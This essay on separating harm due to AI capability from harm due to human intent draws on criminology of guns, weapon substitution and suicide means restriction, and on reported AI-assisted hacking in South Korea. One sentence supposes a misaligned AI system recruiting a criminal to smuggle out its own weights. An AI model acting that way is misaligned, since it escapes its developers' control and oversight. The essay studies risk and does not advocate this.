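# Separating the risk that comes from AI capability from the risk that comes from human intent

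## What would it mean to separate the danger of a tool from the intent of its user?

When someone uses an AI system to do harm, the damage depends on what that person wants and on what the system lets them do. The same is true of guns and explosives, and criminologists have spent decades trying to measure how much a weapon adds to the danger of the person holding it. Researchers who study AI risk now face a similar problem in estimating how much more harm capable AI would bring if people's motives stayed the same. With AI, unlike with guns, the system itself may also do harm that nobody wanted.

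Suppose two people want to break into the computers of hospitals and companies, copy records and demand money to keep them private. They are equally greedy and patient. One has ordinary scanning software, which lists weak points in a website, and must do the rest of the work himself. The other has an AI agent, a program that writes code, runs it, reads the result and tries again with little supervision. If the second person does more damage, the tool accounts for the difference.

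Nobody could run that comparison with real criminals, but a case in South Korea comes close because the same man allegedly broke into companies before and after he added an AI agent. In October 2026 the Seoul police announced that they had caught seven people who allegedly stole 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). The alleged ringleader, aged 32, started with a website scanner. At the end of August he added an AI coding agent and Artex, a system that automates the mock break-ins companies usually hire experts to carry out, according to 何's *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (2026). Over the next 44 days he got into 60 companies, which leaves roughly 30 for the previous twelve months, so his pace rose from two or three break-ins a month to about forty. The police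 said that an attack on this scale used to take a whole hacking group.

This case has obvious flaws as an experiment. By August, the man had a year of practice and six alleged accomplices. He had taught himself from videos and blogs, but he had also spent about three years running simulated attacks for a security company. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a less skilled attacker, who breached 14 companies with two commercial AI agents and left gaping holes in his own work. A count of break-ins also cannot show whether the Seoul suspect succeeded more often or simply tried more often. That last limitation matters more than it may seem, and explaining why requires some definitions.

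### Motive, intent, attempt

A motive is a person's wish to cause a harm, whether or not they act on it. Intent is what a person is trying to bring about in a given act, together with how determined they are. An attempt is an act done to cause the harm. Many people have a motive for years without making an attempt, because they fear getting caught or see no way to succeed. The number of attempts can therefore change even if everyone's motives stay the same.

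An AI system's capability is what it can do, or enable a person to do, if someone uses it for that purpose or it acts toward it on its own. A system may be capable of a harmful act but almost never commit it. Its propensity is how likely it is to commit the act.

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims or taking actions that its developers and users did not intend. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines both terms more narrowly. It limits misuse to what a user does against the developer's wishes, and misalignment to harm that the system causes knowingly, in a broad sense of "knowingly". Under this definition, a developer that used its own system to harm the public would not be committing misuse. The wider definition of misuse is better for separating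 capability from intent, because it makes no difference to the victims whether the person who gave the instruction worked for the developer.

Shah and colleagues sort risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because the defences against a hostile person differ from the defences against a hostile system. They do not present this as a clean classification. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help smuggle out its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and that case would involve both a hostile system and a hostile person.

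### Threat as capability and intent

Defence analysts have a rule of thumb that threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer on Cold War disarmament, where it read "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent". Because the terms are multiplied, reducing either to zero removes the threat. Singer wanted to reduce capability by handing weapons over to the United Nations. Greenhough notes that the fall of the Soviet Union ended the threat instead, by removing the intent. Singer's formula describes how dangerous one side believes the other to be, and it does not predict how many people would die.

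The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a May 2026 report on AI and global security, puts this rule inside a larger one that American security agencies use:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers the actors, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let a threat through, such as an unpatched hospital server or an institution with poor oversight. Consequence is the harm that follows. The formula is appealing because it identifies several places to intervene. The Federation gives polio as one example. Vaccination sharply lowered the risk without eliminating the virus, mostly by reducing the number of people it could infect.

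AI can affect every term. It can let a gang run more operations at once, add opaque software that defenders struggle to secure, and shorten the time they have to respond. The Federation also asks policymakers to state first whether a proposal treats the actor as humans, humans working with AI, or AI systems themselves. If only humans count as actors, AI belongs under capability, and intent always belongs to a person. If an AI system can pursue goals of its own, it may supply both the capability and the intent.

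The Federation warns its readers to treat the formula as a heuristic, a warning that goes back to the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) objected that multiplying the factors leaves out correlations among them, which intelligent attackers create by adapting to what they find. Suppose guards cover a building on half of all days, an attack always fails on those days and always succeeds on the others, and attackers come on half of all days. Multiplying the averages gives a one in four chance of a successful attack on any given day. With the same averages, the chance rises to one in two if attackers watch the building and come only when the guards are away, and falls to zero if bad information sends them only on guarded days.

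An analyst can fix the arithmetic by defining the second factor as the probability of success given that an attack occurs. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, showed that the difficulty then reappears in that probability. An attacker might strike only on a day when the chance of success is at least *p*. A patient attacker sets *p* high, waits longer and succeeds more often. The success rate therefore depends on the attacker's patience, which the formula leaves out.

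They also calculated how many more people could die because of this mistake. In their example, an attacker will strike one of two targets, A or B. An attack on A has a 30% chance of success and one on B a 60% chance, and a successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, saving 900,000 lives if an attack on it succeeds, or both lightly, saving 800,000 whichever attack succeeds. Conventional analysis predicts an attack on B, so the defender protects only B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B will work, and switches to A if it won't, defending B alone saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defence saves 576,000. Cox proposes that the defender work out the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one.

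Multiplication can still be useful, but analysts can't account for AI by raising one factor and leaving the others at their old values.

### Expected harm in two worlds

For measuring what AI adds, the most convenient version drops the word "threat" and counts events. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from each route of attack as

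expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm done by a success. AI's contribution is then the harm with AI minus the harm at baseline:

added harm = (*N*₁ × *P*₁ × *h*₁) − (*N*₀ × *P*₀ × *h*₀)

with the subscript 1 for the world with AI and 0 for the world without, summed over all the routes. As Anterola and colleagues point out, the difference can come through more attempts, a higher chance of success, worse damage per success, or some mixture.

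The probability of success often depends on a chain of steps. A network intruder has to get in, gain privileges, find the data and get it out, and failure at any step ends the attack. Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the earlier ones having succeeded. Small improvements at each step compound. A ten-step attack succeeds about 35% of the time if each step has a 90% chance of success, and about 60% of the time if each has a 95% chance.

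Isolating the tool's effect also requires that the two worlds contain the same people with the same motives. Otherwise, the model could be blamed for a rise in hatred or poverty that only coincided with its arrival. The baseline world must also be realistic, which means it still contains search engines, textbooks, scanning software and accomplices for hire. The Seoul suspect's baseline was already about thirty break-ins a year, so only what exceeded that could be due to AI.

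### Why the same motives can produce more attempts

AI can lead more people to attempt harm even if their motives stay the same, and overlooking this can hide most of its effect. Brown and Cox's attacker, for example, acts only when success looks likely enough. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a hundred people would like to commit a certain fraud, and that each has a fixed minimum chance of success below which they won't try. Without AI, an attempt succeeds 10% of the time and five people try, for an average of 0.5 successes. With AI, the rate is 30% and forty people try, for an average of 12. An experiment that gave AI to a fixed group and measured only their success rate would show a threefold improvement, while the harm had grown twenty-four times.

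People decide whether to attempt an attack based on how likely they think they are to succeed, and they can overestimate their chances. After hackers, apparently using AI agents, broke into at least seven South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, President Lee Jae Myung said publicly that AI now makes hacking easy even for people without special skills (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). Someone who has long wanted to try hacking may do so after hearing this, whether or not it is true of them. If hacking is still hard for them, their attempts add to the total and lower the average success rate.

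A better tool can also reduce the number of attempts, but that doesn't prove it has made anyone safer. Someone who wants one success and then stops will need fewer tries with a better tool. Advice can also deter people by showing them that a plan would fail. In Brown and Cox's two-target example, an attacker who can learn beforehand whether each plan will work doesn't attack when neither will, so the probability of any attack drops from 100% to 72%. They count this as the safest case for the defender. By their figures, though, every attack that takes place now succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%.

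### Two intuitions, and what depends on them

In American arguments over guns, one side says that guns don't kill people, people kill people. The slogan has reasons behind it. A tool harms nobody until someone uses it. Most owners of any common tool never hurt anyone with it, so a restriction falls mainly on people who were no danger. And someone determined enough will find another way, so taking the tool away changes the method but doesn't save the victim. Applied to AI, the argument is that the Seoul suspect was the problem, because he was robbing companies before he had an agent.

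In reply, one can accept that the robber was the problem and still ask about the other sixty companies. Few people are determined enough to accept any sacrifice and use any means. Many act on impulse or give up when the task becomes hard. For them, the tool at hand can determine whether they make an attempt and how much harm it does. Research on guns has tested this by comparing attacks with different weapons but seemingly similar intent.

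Both sides can accept the formula. *N* is zero if no one is willing to attack, and *P* is zero if no attack can succeed, so each side can point to a factor without which there is no harm. Because harm is the product of the two, it makes little sense to ask which is "really" responsible, at least until someone says how to divide responsibility between the factors of a product. The two sides disagree about how much the outcome changes when the tool changes and the motive stays the same, which is an empirical question.

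Much policy depends on the answer. If capability drives the harm, it makes sense to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. This is the core of what Shah and colleagues propose against misuse. They would protect the model's weights from theft, limit the riskiest abilities to vetted users, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and watch for people trying to get around the refusals. If determined people would do about as much damage without those capabilities, it is better to focus on stopping them through policing and deterrence. Deterrence acts on *N*, and it has no counterpart in the safety analysis of bridges or reactors, because the threat of punishment doesn't affect whether they fail.

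Aligning AI systems, so that they pursue the aims people give them, is meant to prevent harm that no human intended. But it can also make misuse worse, because a system that reliably does what its user wants is more useful to every user, including an extortionist. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think techniques that do not are possible in principle.

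## Does the weapon change who dies when attackers intend the same thing?

The criminologist Marvin Wolfgang, who studied homicides in Philadelphia, gave the best-known statement of the view that people determined to kill will do so with whatever weapon they can get. In 1958 he wrote that the absence of a gun would prevent few shooting deaths, because the offender "would select some other weapon to achieve the same destructive goal". He made an exception for killings between felons and police officers. On this view, the weapon mostly shows what the attacker wanted, and the victim dies because the attacker was determined enough.

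Wolfgang's claim is partly about whether people would switch weapons, which is a separate question, but it also assumes that the replacement weapon would kill about as often as the gun. Criminologists have tested that assumption by looking for an instrumentality effect, which is the effect of the weapon itself on the outcome of an attack when the attacker's intent is held constant. In the expected-harm formula, this effect changes the probability that an attack kills but not the number of attacks.

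### Guns and knives in Chicago

Ten years after Wolfgang, the law professor Franklin Zimring tested the claim on Chicago police records from 1965 to 1967 in *Is Gun Control Likely To Reduce Violent Killings?* He conceded that it was true of some killers, such as a gangland assassin, who would turn to something like dynamite if he couldn't get a gun. But he thought many killers had a more ambiguous intention. They wanted to hurt someone and accepted some risk of killing, but would stop once they had won the fight. If a man in a bar fight stops as soon as his opponent goes down, whether the opponent lives depends on the weapon. If such attacks are common, and knives kill less often than guns, replacing guns with knives would save lives even if every fight still took place.

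The files didn't record what attackers had intended, so Zimring looked for indirect signs of intent among the roughly 550 homicides of 1967. The police attributed 82% of them to altercations over money, drink, jealousy or domestic matters, and 12% to robbery. The killer was a friend, acquaintance, lover, spouse or relative of the victim in 68% of cases, and the police noted that one or both had been drinking in 54%. Of the people who died from gunshots, 70% had only one wound, although most guns can fire several times and someone set on killing would presumably have kept shooting.

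Most of these signs are weak. *The Situational Role of Firearms in Violent Encounters*, Wells's report to the US National Institute of Justice, reviews the objections that Wright, Rossi and Daly raised in 1983. An attacker can form a clear intention to kill seconds before he acts, even in a quarrel over a small bet on billiards. Alcohol may remove a person's scruples and make him more single-minded. People who know each other may be more willing to hurt each other than strangers are, and later studies found that violence between them tends to be worse. Wright and his colleagues concluded only that Zimring's evidence could not rule out that most killers meant to kill, which seems right. The single wounds are better evidence because they concern what the attacker did, but an attacker who wants to kill may also stop firing when he sees his victim fall.

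Zimring's comparison of weapons doesn't require knowing how many killers were single-minded. It requires only that people who attacked with guns and people who attacked with knives had similar intentions. These are the police counts for the three years:

| Weapon | Non-fatal attacks | Killings | Share of attacks that killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | 16,127 | 391 | 2.4% |
| Gun | 5,583 | 777 | 12.2% |

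The last column shows killings as a share of all attacks, fatal and non-fatal, which is 391 out of 16,518 for knives and 777 out of 6,360 for guns. By this count, a gun attack was about five times as likely to kill as a knife attack.

Victims may have reported gun attacks more reliably than knife attacks. Zimring pointed out that this would strengthen his case, because the police would have missed many non-fatal knife attacks and the true death rate for knives would be even lower than 2.4%. A stronger objection is that many knife attacks are half-hearted, while gun attacks are serious. For this to explain the whole gap, more than three-quarters of the reported knife attacks would have to be half-hearted, even if every gun attack was serious.

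To see whether that was plausible, Zimring checked police reports of 366 knife attacks and 247 gun attacks from four weeks in late 1967 for where the wounds were. He reasoned that few people who want to inflict a superficial wound stab someone in the chest or neck by mistake. Seventy percent of the knife attacks caused a wound to the head, neck or trunk, against 56% of the gun attacks. Knife attackers were also more likely to wound their victims several times. He then deliberately tilted the comparison against his case by counting a knife attack as serious only if it left a puncture wound in one of those areas, while counting every gun attack as serious, including the misses. Even on those assumptions, gun attacks killed two and a half times as often as serious knife attacks.

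Wound location is only a rough guide to intent. A person with a knife stands within reach of the victim's chest, whereas a shooter may aim at the chest and hit a leg, or miss altogether, as 12% did. Accuracy probably explains part of the gap between 70% and 56%. Wells adds that people often don't report trivial injuries, so police records overstate the share of serious-looking wounds, whatever the weapon. Still, the critics' argument requires a difference in intent large enough to produce a fivefold difference in deaths, and Zimring found no sign of one.

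He refused to turn the ratio into a forecast. Some of the people who killed with guns would have killed with whatever they had, and he couldn't tell how many, so the fivefold gap didn't show that removing guns would prevent four-fifths of gun deaths. He said only that the effect looked "quite substantial".

### Comparing one gun with another

Comparing shootings with stabbings doesn't isolate the effect of the weapon, because the attackers may differ too. Stabbing someone takes strength and closeness, so not everyone who could pull a trigger could do it, and someone who plans a killing may get hold of a gun first. Zimring (1972), in *The Medium Is the Message*, avoided much of this difficulty by comparing shootings with other shootings, sorted by calibre, which is roughly the width of the bullet. Firing a .22 is the same act as firing a .38, and it seems unlikely that many attackers chose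 the calibre to suit how badly they wanted the victim dead. Most probably used the gun they had. To the extent that this is true, calibre varies much as if an experiment had assigned the guns at random.

Zimring found that fatal and non-fatal shootings involved similar people in similar circumstances, and that the chance of death rose sharply with calibre. He inferred that luck plays a large part in who survives, since a small change in a bullet's path can decide whether the victim lives, and that a more powerful gun makes death more likely. He called this effect of the weapon "instrumentality".

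Decades later, Braga and Cook (2018), in *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot*, repeated the test with better records. Experts still disagreed about how much the weapon mattered. In a survey that Braga and Cook cite, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked gun policy experts what share of deaths would happen anyway by other means if a policy prevented some gun homicides. The typical answer was 90% among experts who favoured permissive laws and 20% among those who favoured restrictive laws.

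Braga and Cook studied all 221 gun homicides that the Boston police recorded from 2010 to 2014 and a random sample of 300 of the 1,012 non-fatal shootings. After they removed shotgun cases and a few errors, 511 shootings remained, 220 of them fatal. The victims who died closely resembled those who survived. Most were young men with long records of court appearances, and most of the shootings arose from gang or drug conflicts. The only clear difference in circumstances was that 25% of the fatal shootings happened indoors, compared with 13% of the non-fatal ones.

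Investigators had established the calibre in 367 cases. Braga and Cook first checked whether calibre was associated with anything that might reveal the shooter's intent or skill. They found no statistically significant link between calibre and the number of shots, the number or location of wounds, the victim's age, sex, race or criminal record, or the reason for the attack.

They then estimated how calibre affected the odds of death, meaning the number of victims who die for each one who survives. They adjusted for the victim's characteristics, the neighbourhood and whether the shooting happened indoors.

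| Calibre | Survived | Died | Adjusted odds of death, relative to small | Approximate death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (.22, .25, .32) | 38 | 23 | 1 | 12% |
| Medium (.38, .380, 9 mm) | 113 | 100 | 2.25 | 17% |
| Large (.357 Magnum, .40, .45 and others) | 33 | 60 | 4.54 | 29% |

The death rates in the last column are rough estimates from the counts. Braga and Cook included nearly all the deaths but fewer than a third of the survivors, so their sample overstates how deadly shootings are. Scaling up the survivors corrects for this, if the cases with unknown calibre resemble the rest. *Guns Do Kill People* (2018), Braga and Cook's essay for general readers in The Regulatory Review, describes death as nearly five times as likely with a large-calibre gun. That is about right for the odds of death, but the death rate is closer to two and a half times as high.

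They used their model to estimate how many people would have died if every shooter had used a small-calibre gun and nothing else had changed. It predicted 39.5% fewer gun homicides. The effect is slightly smaller in the raw counts, where deaths would have fallen by about a third if every victim had faced the small-calibre death rate of 12%. The unadjusted odds ratios are also lower than the adjusted ones, at about 1.5 for medium calibres and 3.0 for large. Adjusting for other factors should have changed little if calibre were effectively random, so the exact size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

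Braga and Cook acknowledge that the guns were not assigned at random. Shooters with larger-calibre guns may have been more determined or more skilful in ways that police files don't capture. Finding no difference also doesn't prove that there is none, especially with only 61 small-calibre cases. For example, the odds that the gun was large-calibre rather than small-calibre were about twice as high when the wound was to the head or neck as when it was to a limb, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from below one to more than six. Calibre was also missing for 37% of the survivors and 17% of the dead, although Braga and Cook found no pattern in the missing data.

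The Boston data also suggest that luck alone doesn't determine which victims die. Sixty-five percent of those who died had more than one wound, compared with 27% of survivors, and their shooters had fired more often. Greater determination presumably explains some of that difference. But it can explain the calibre effect only if more determined shooters also tended to carry larger-calibre guns, and Braga and Cook found little sign that they did.

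NRA-ILA (2019), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, objected that the study tested calibre but not cartridge, bullet weight or bullet design. This is a fair point about ballistics, but it doesn't help Wolfgang's argument, because these are properties of the weapon and its ammunition. The Boston counts are some evidence that power matters apart from width. A .380 and a 9 mm fire bullets of almost the same width, but the 9 mm is more powerful. In the sample, 17 of the 49 people shot with a .380 died, compared with 65 of the 115 shot with a 9 mm.

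### Do determined attackers choose deadlier weapons?

A better argument against the instrumentality effect is that people who mean to kill have good reason to bring a gun, so gun attacks would kill more often even if guns were no deadlier than knives. Comparing calibres reduces this problem, but it covers only people who were shot. It leaves out shots that missed and confrontations in which nobody fired because the threat was enough.

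Kleck and McElrath (1991), in *Effects of Weaponry on Human Violence*, studied violence between strangers using American crime surveys from 1979 to 1985 and the FBI's homicide records for 1982. They asked how weapons affected whether a threatening encounter became an attack, whether the attack caused an injury, and whether the injury killed the victim. Guns and knives made an attack less likely. An attack with a gun was less likely to injure anyone, but an injured victim was more likely to die.

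A deadlier weapon can lead to fewer attacks during robberies. Wells describes a study of robberies in a Texas city in which robbers with a gun or a knife always began with an order and a threat, while 78% of those with a club or no weapon began with force. A robber with a gun usually doesn't need to hurt anyone to get the money. Even so, other research found that gun robberies were about three times as likely as knife robberies to end in the victim's death.

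According to Wells, Kleck and McElrath's results still implied that a gun increased the overall risk of death, because the deadliness of gunshot wounds outweighed the gun's other effects. But they suggested that even this effect would shrink and "could easily disappear altogether" if the attacker's motivation were properly measured.

They had no measure of intent, so they used the type of crime as one substitute, reasoning that robbers have longer records of violence than people who commit simple assaults and are therefore more willing to do harm. In a similar analysis published in 1996, Felson and Messner found that an injured victim's odds of dying were over forty times as high if the attacker had a gun as if he had no weapon, and about four times as high if he had a knife. But they assumed that assault reflects the stronger intent, because a robber wants money and an assailant wants to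 hurt someone. Since the researchers disagreed about which crime reflects the stronger intent, it is hard to believe that either set of controls held intent constant.

### Asking attackers what they intended

Researchers can also ask attackers what they intended. Wells and Horney (2002), in *Weapon Effects and Individual Intent to do Harm*, analysed more than 2,000 violent and potentially violent incidents that offenders described in interviews. Wells's report, which explains the method, covers 533 men who had recently entered prison in Nebraska. Each man described fights he had been in and quarrels that could have turned violent but did not. For each incident, he reported whether he had a weapon, how he used it, and whether he had intended to seriously injure the other person. Wells then compared each man's incidents with one another, so a lasting taste for violence could not explain the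 differences.

In Wells's data, the apparent effect of a gun changed little once the model included intent. It should have mostly vanished if a gun were only a sign of intent. The coefficient for the effect of having a gun on the likelihood of an attack fell from 0.79 to 0.67, and the one for the effect of firing a gun on the likelihood that an injury was severe fell from 2.47 to 2.38. Intent also had a clear effect of its own at every stage.

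The following probabilities come from Wells's models, except for the last column, which multiplies the two before it and is therefore only approximate.

| Intent to injure seriously | Means of attack | Injury, if attacked | Severe, if injured | Severe injury, if attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No weapon | 56% | 28% | 16% |
| No | Gun fired | 34% | 81% | 28% |
| No | Other weapon | 68% | 57% | 39% |
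| Yes | No weapon | 70% | 43% | 30% |
| Yes | Gun fired | 49% | 89% | 44% |
| Yes | Other weapon | 80% | 72% | 58% |

A man who fired a gun without intending serious injury was about as likely to cause it as an unarmed man who did intend it. But an attack with a knife, bat or bottle was more likely to cause severe injury than an attack with a gun, because only about 36% of gun attacks hit their target, compared with 89% of attacks with other weapons. Only nine of the injured opponents died, too few to estimate how often each weapon killed.

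With misses that common, the Chicago police may have counted too few gun attacks, since people probably don't report every shot that misses them. If the Nebraska hit rates also held in Chicago and the police knew of every wound, the death rate would drop to about 5% for guns and 2% for knives. The gap would shrink from fivefold to about two and a half times. This correction is crude because it combines two places and periods, but it suggests that misses alone can't explain the difference.

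Wells disagreed with Kleck and McElrath about whether weapons prevent attacks. In his data, men who did not intend serious injury attacked in 41% of incidents when unarmed, 58% when they had a gun and 80% when they had another weapon. Wells and Horney also reported that a gun or a knife made an attack more likely. The studies may conflict because they sampled different incidents. The crime surveys that Kleck and McElrath used counted an incident only if someone had made a threat or an attack, whereas Wells included arguments with neither. He also left out robberies, in which a threat often replaces an attack. A gun could therefore make an attack more likely in an ordinary quarrel but less likely in a robbery.

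The weapon might also matter more for some attackers than for others. A man bent on serious harm might make up for a poor weapon with extra effort, as Wolfgang supposed, so a gun would make little difference. Or a gun might make the most difference for those who most want to do harm. Felson and Messner found a stronger gun effect in assaults than in robberies, and took this to support the idea that guns help people carry out harmful intentions. Wells measured intent directly and found no statistically significant interaction between guns and intent at any stage. But his test was weak, because the men described fewer than four incidents each on average, and nearly half had attacked in either every incident or none.

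His method also relies on prisoners' memories of what they intended, sometimes years earlier, in answer to a yes-or-no question. A man who put someone in hospital may decide afterwards that he must have meant to. Wells and Horney cautioned that people who want to do the most harm may be more likely to choose a gun, which makes the gun's own effect harder to estimate.

Phillips and Maume (2007), in *Have Gun Will Shoot?*, found more support for the critics. They interviewed 100 men imprisoned for an aggravated assault or homicide that grew out of a personal conflict. Each man described that conflict and a similar one from the same period that had not become violent. Comparing each man's two conflicts removed differences between violent and peaceable men. Guns contributed to the violence, but their effect fell substantially once Phillips and Maume accounted for what the man intended in each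 conflict. Some attacks, such as shooting from a moving car or taking on a group, could not have happened at that moment without a gun. In a few cases, Phillips and Maume thought the attacker would have hunted the victim down later with another weapon. In the remaining cases, they concluded that not having a gun would sometimes have prevented the violence regardless of intent.

The gun's effect may have dropped because men who already meant to do harm brought guns, as the critics argue. But a gun may also help to create the intent, a possibility that psychologists have tested in laboratories. A man who would have walked away from a fistfight may decide to shoot because he can. Controlling for his intent would then make the gun's effect look too small. It is hard to tell from interviews after the event which explanation is right. Either way, Phillips and Maume studied how conflicts turn violent,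 so their result doesn't contradict the Boston finding that larger bullets are more likely to kill the people they hit.

Comparisons between countries fit the idea that weapons matter, though they are weaker evidence because countries differ in many other ways. Libby and Corzine (2007) note in *Lethal Weapons* that the United States has a high homicide rate for an industrialised country, but its level of serious assault is similar to or lower than that of many others. Widespread guns could explain why a similar amount of violence kills more people there.

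Reviews of the field have supported an instrumentality effect. Cook (1991), in *Technology of Personal Violence*, concluded from two decades of research that the type of weapon has a pervasive influence on violent encounters. Braga, Douglas and colleagues (2021), in *Firearm instrumentality*, a survey in the *Annual Review of Criminology*, found considerable evidence that guns contribute to deaths in assaults that would otherwise have been non-fatal. Braga and Cook are not neutral, since each was partly judging his own research. But Kleck and McElrath's data also support their central point, that victims are more likely to die when the wound comes from a gun.

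## If one tool is withheld, do people find another that works as well?

Attacks with guns kill more often than attacks with knives, but how many lives would be saved by making guns harder to get also depends on what attackers would do without them. Criminologists call switching to another tool substitution. An attacker who can't get a gun might find something equally deadly, in which case withholding the gun saves nobody. He might instead use a knife, which kills less often, or give up.

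Without guns, the share of deaths that would still happen equals the share of attackers who would use another weapon, multiplied by how often that weapon kills compared with a gun. If half of all attackers switched to a weapon half as deadly as a gun, a quarter of the deaths would still occur.

The gun-policy experts RAND surveyed were in effect estimating this product. The permissive camp put it at 90% and the restrictive camp at 20%, so for every hundred gun homicides prevented, the first estimate means 10 lives saved and the second means 80.

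In Zimring's Chicago figures, gun attacks killed about five times as often as knife attacks. At that ratio, about 20% of the deaths would still happen if every attacker switched to a knife and nobody gave up, so the 20% answer looks less optimistic than it sounds. With a rough correction for unreported misses, the ratio falls to two and a half, and the share of deaths that would happen anyway rises to 40%. Reaching 90% would take something more, such as a replacement nearly as deadly as a gun, or gun killers so much more determined than the average knife attacker that they would keep stabbing until the victim died. Some surely are that determined, as Zimring accepted. But the experts' answers followed their policy preferences so closely that the survey is better evidence of how much they disagree than of what attackers do.

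A replacement can also be more harmful than the original. Some opponents of handgun bans, Kleck among them, have argued that criminals who lost their handguns would turn to rifles and shotguns, which do more damage. Suppose that handgun attacks kill 12% of the time and knife attacks 2.4%, in line with Zimring's figures, and that long-gun attacks kill 24% of the time, an invented figure. If more than 44% of handgun attackers moved to long guns and the rest to knives, a ban would increase deaths. The usual reply is that rifles are hard to conceal, so few people would carry one to a bar, and many quarrels that now involve a handgun would involve no gun at all. The effect of a ban therefore depends on how many people would switch and to what, which death rates alone don't show.

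### When a common means of suicide disappears

Governments rarely remove a weapon from a whole country at once, so homicide offers few clean tests of substitution. Suicide offers better ones because several countries have changed the supply of a poison that many people used to end their lives. The change affected everyone, suicidal or not, so it works as a natural experiment in which the means change while motives stay roughly the same.

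British homes once burned coal gas, which contained lethal amounts of carbon monoxide. In the early 1960s it accounted for more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers gradually made household gas safe, partly by switching to natural gas. A systematic review, *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021), reports that between 1962–63 and 1970–71 the rate of suicide by gas fell by more than 80% and the overall rate fell by a third. In absolute terms, the overall fall was about 92% as large as the fall in gas suicides. Unless suicides by other methods would have fallen anyway, few of the people who would have used gas can have died by another method.

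Miller and Bhalla (2010), in *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality*, overstated the evidence when they wrote that other methods did not rise to compensate. Lim and colleagues found that over about a decade, suicides by other methods rose by 28% in England and Wales and by 57% in Scotland, where the overall rate fell by only 10% between 1962 and 1975. Some of this rise may be due to people switching methods. But psychiatric medicines and cars also became more widely available in those years, and Lim and colleagues think such background trends are the more likely explanation.

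In some countries, total suicides rose. Gas suicides almost vanished in the Netherlands, yet the overall suicide rate rose by 31% between 1962 and 1973. Switching can't explain the whole increase, because suicides by other methods rose about two and a half times as much as gas suicides fell. But the Dutch figures are still consistent with everyone who would have used gas switching to another method.

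The review covered 62 studies from 26 countries. After the 29 restrictions with usable figures, suicides by the restricted poison fell by a median of 1.18 per 100,000 people, and suicides by other methods fell by a median of 0.09. Lim and colleagues plotted one change against the other. They reasoned that the line would have a slope of −1 if every prevented death were replaced by a death from another method. The slope was −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.14, and they concluded that changes in other methods were coincidental.

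That test is weaker than it looks because the published equation predicts the change in the restricted poison from the change in other methods. Its slope therefore shrinks towards zero if other methods vary a lot for unrelated reasons, as they did here. Judging roughly from the spread of the two sets of figures, even complete switching might have produced a slope of only about −0.2, which is within the reported interval. Only four of the 62 studies used an interrupted time series, the design best suited to separating a policy's effect from an existing trend. So the pooled result doesn't rule out a good deal of switching, and the countries with large, sudden changes are more informative.

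Lim and colleagues cite research on bridges that illustrates partial switching. Suicides by jumping fell by 86% at sites where authorities put up barriers and rose by 44% at sites without them, for a net fall of 28%.

### Sri Lanka's pesticide bans

In the mid-1990s Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world, and about 80% of suicides there involved pesticides. The government had begun banning the most toxic products in 1984, and by 2005 the number of suicides was 44% lower than in 1995. It then phased out three more pesticides between 2008 and 2011. Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, used police records to examine how suicides changed after this phase-out.

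| Suicides per 100,000 people | 2011 | 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | 8.5 | 4.2 | −50% |
| Other methods | 9.9 | 10.1 | +2% |
| All methods | 18.3 | 14.3 | −21% |

The 2% rise in suicides by other methods may understate switching, because those suicides had been falling before the bans. Knipe and colleagues therefore also compared each year with what the trend from 2001 to 2010 predicted. In 2015, there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides than expected and 394 more suicides by other methods. (They give the second figure as 645 at one point, but 394 fits better with their separate estimate of 495 fewer deaths overall.) Suicides by other methods may therefore have replaced 40% to 50% of the prevented pesticide suicides. If the old trend would have continued without the bans, they still saved about 500 lives that year, with a confidence interval of 191 to 828.

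*Trends of poisoning types in Sri Lanka* (Rubbo, Rajapakse and colleagues, 2025) found that hospital admissions for pesticide poisoning kept rising until 2012, while the share of those patients who died halved between 2008 and 2012. People still took pesticides, but the ones they could get were less toxic, and more of them survived. In the expected-harm formula, the probability of death fell while the number of attempts did not. Miller and Bhalla describe a similar pattern in Western Samoa, where suicides rose after a toxic weedkiller arrived and fell after the government banned it, but suicide attempts did not follow the same course.

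After 2012, hospital admissions for pesticide poisoning in Sri Lanka also fell, by 58.5% in five years. Rubbo and colleagues suggest that the replacement products may have cost more, so that fewer households kept them. They found no sign that people had moved to other poisons. But they couldn't have detected a move to hanging from hospital data, and suicide among Sri Lankan men has risen since 2016, mostly by that method.

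The country is also an example of the problem that worried critics of handgun bans. Between 2013 and 2016 the government banned four more pesticides for reasons unrelated to how poisonous they were to people, and some were less deadly than products that stayed on sale. The death rate among poisoned patients then rose slowly to 8% in 2018. It remained far below its level before the first bans, but Rubbo and colleagues think some people may have switched to something more toxic.

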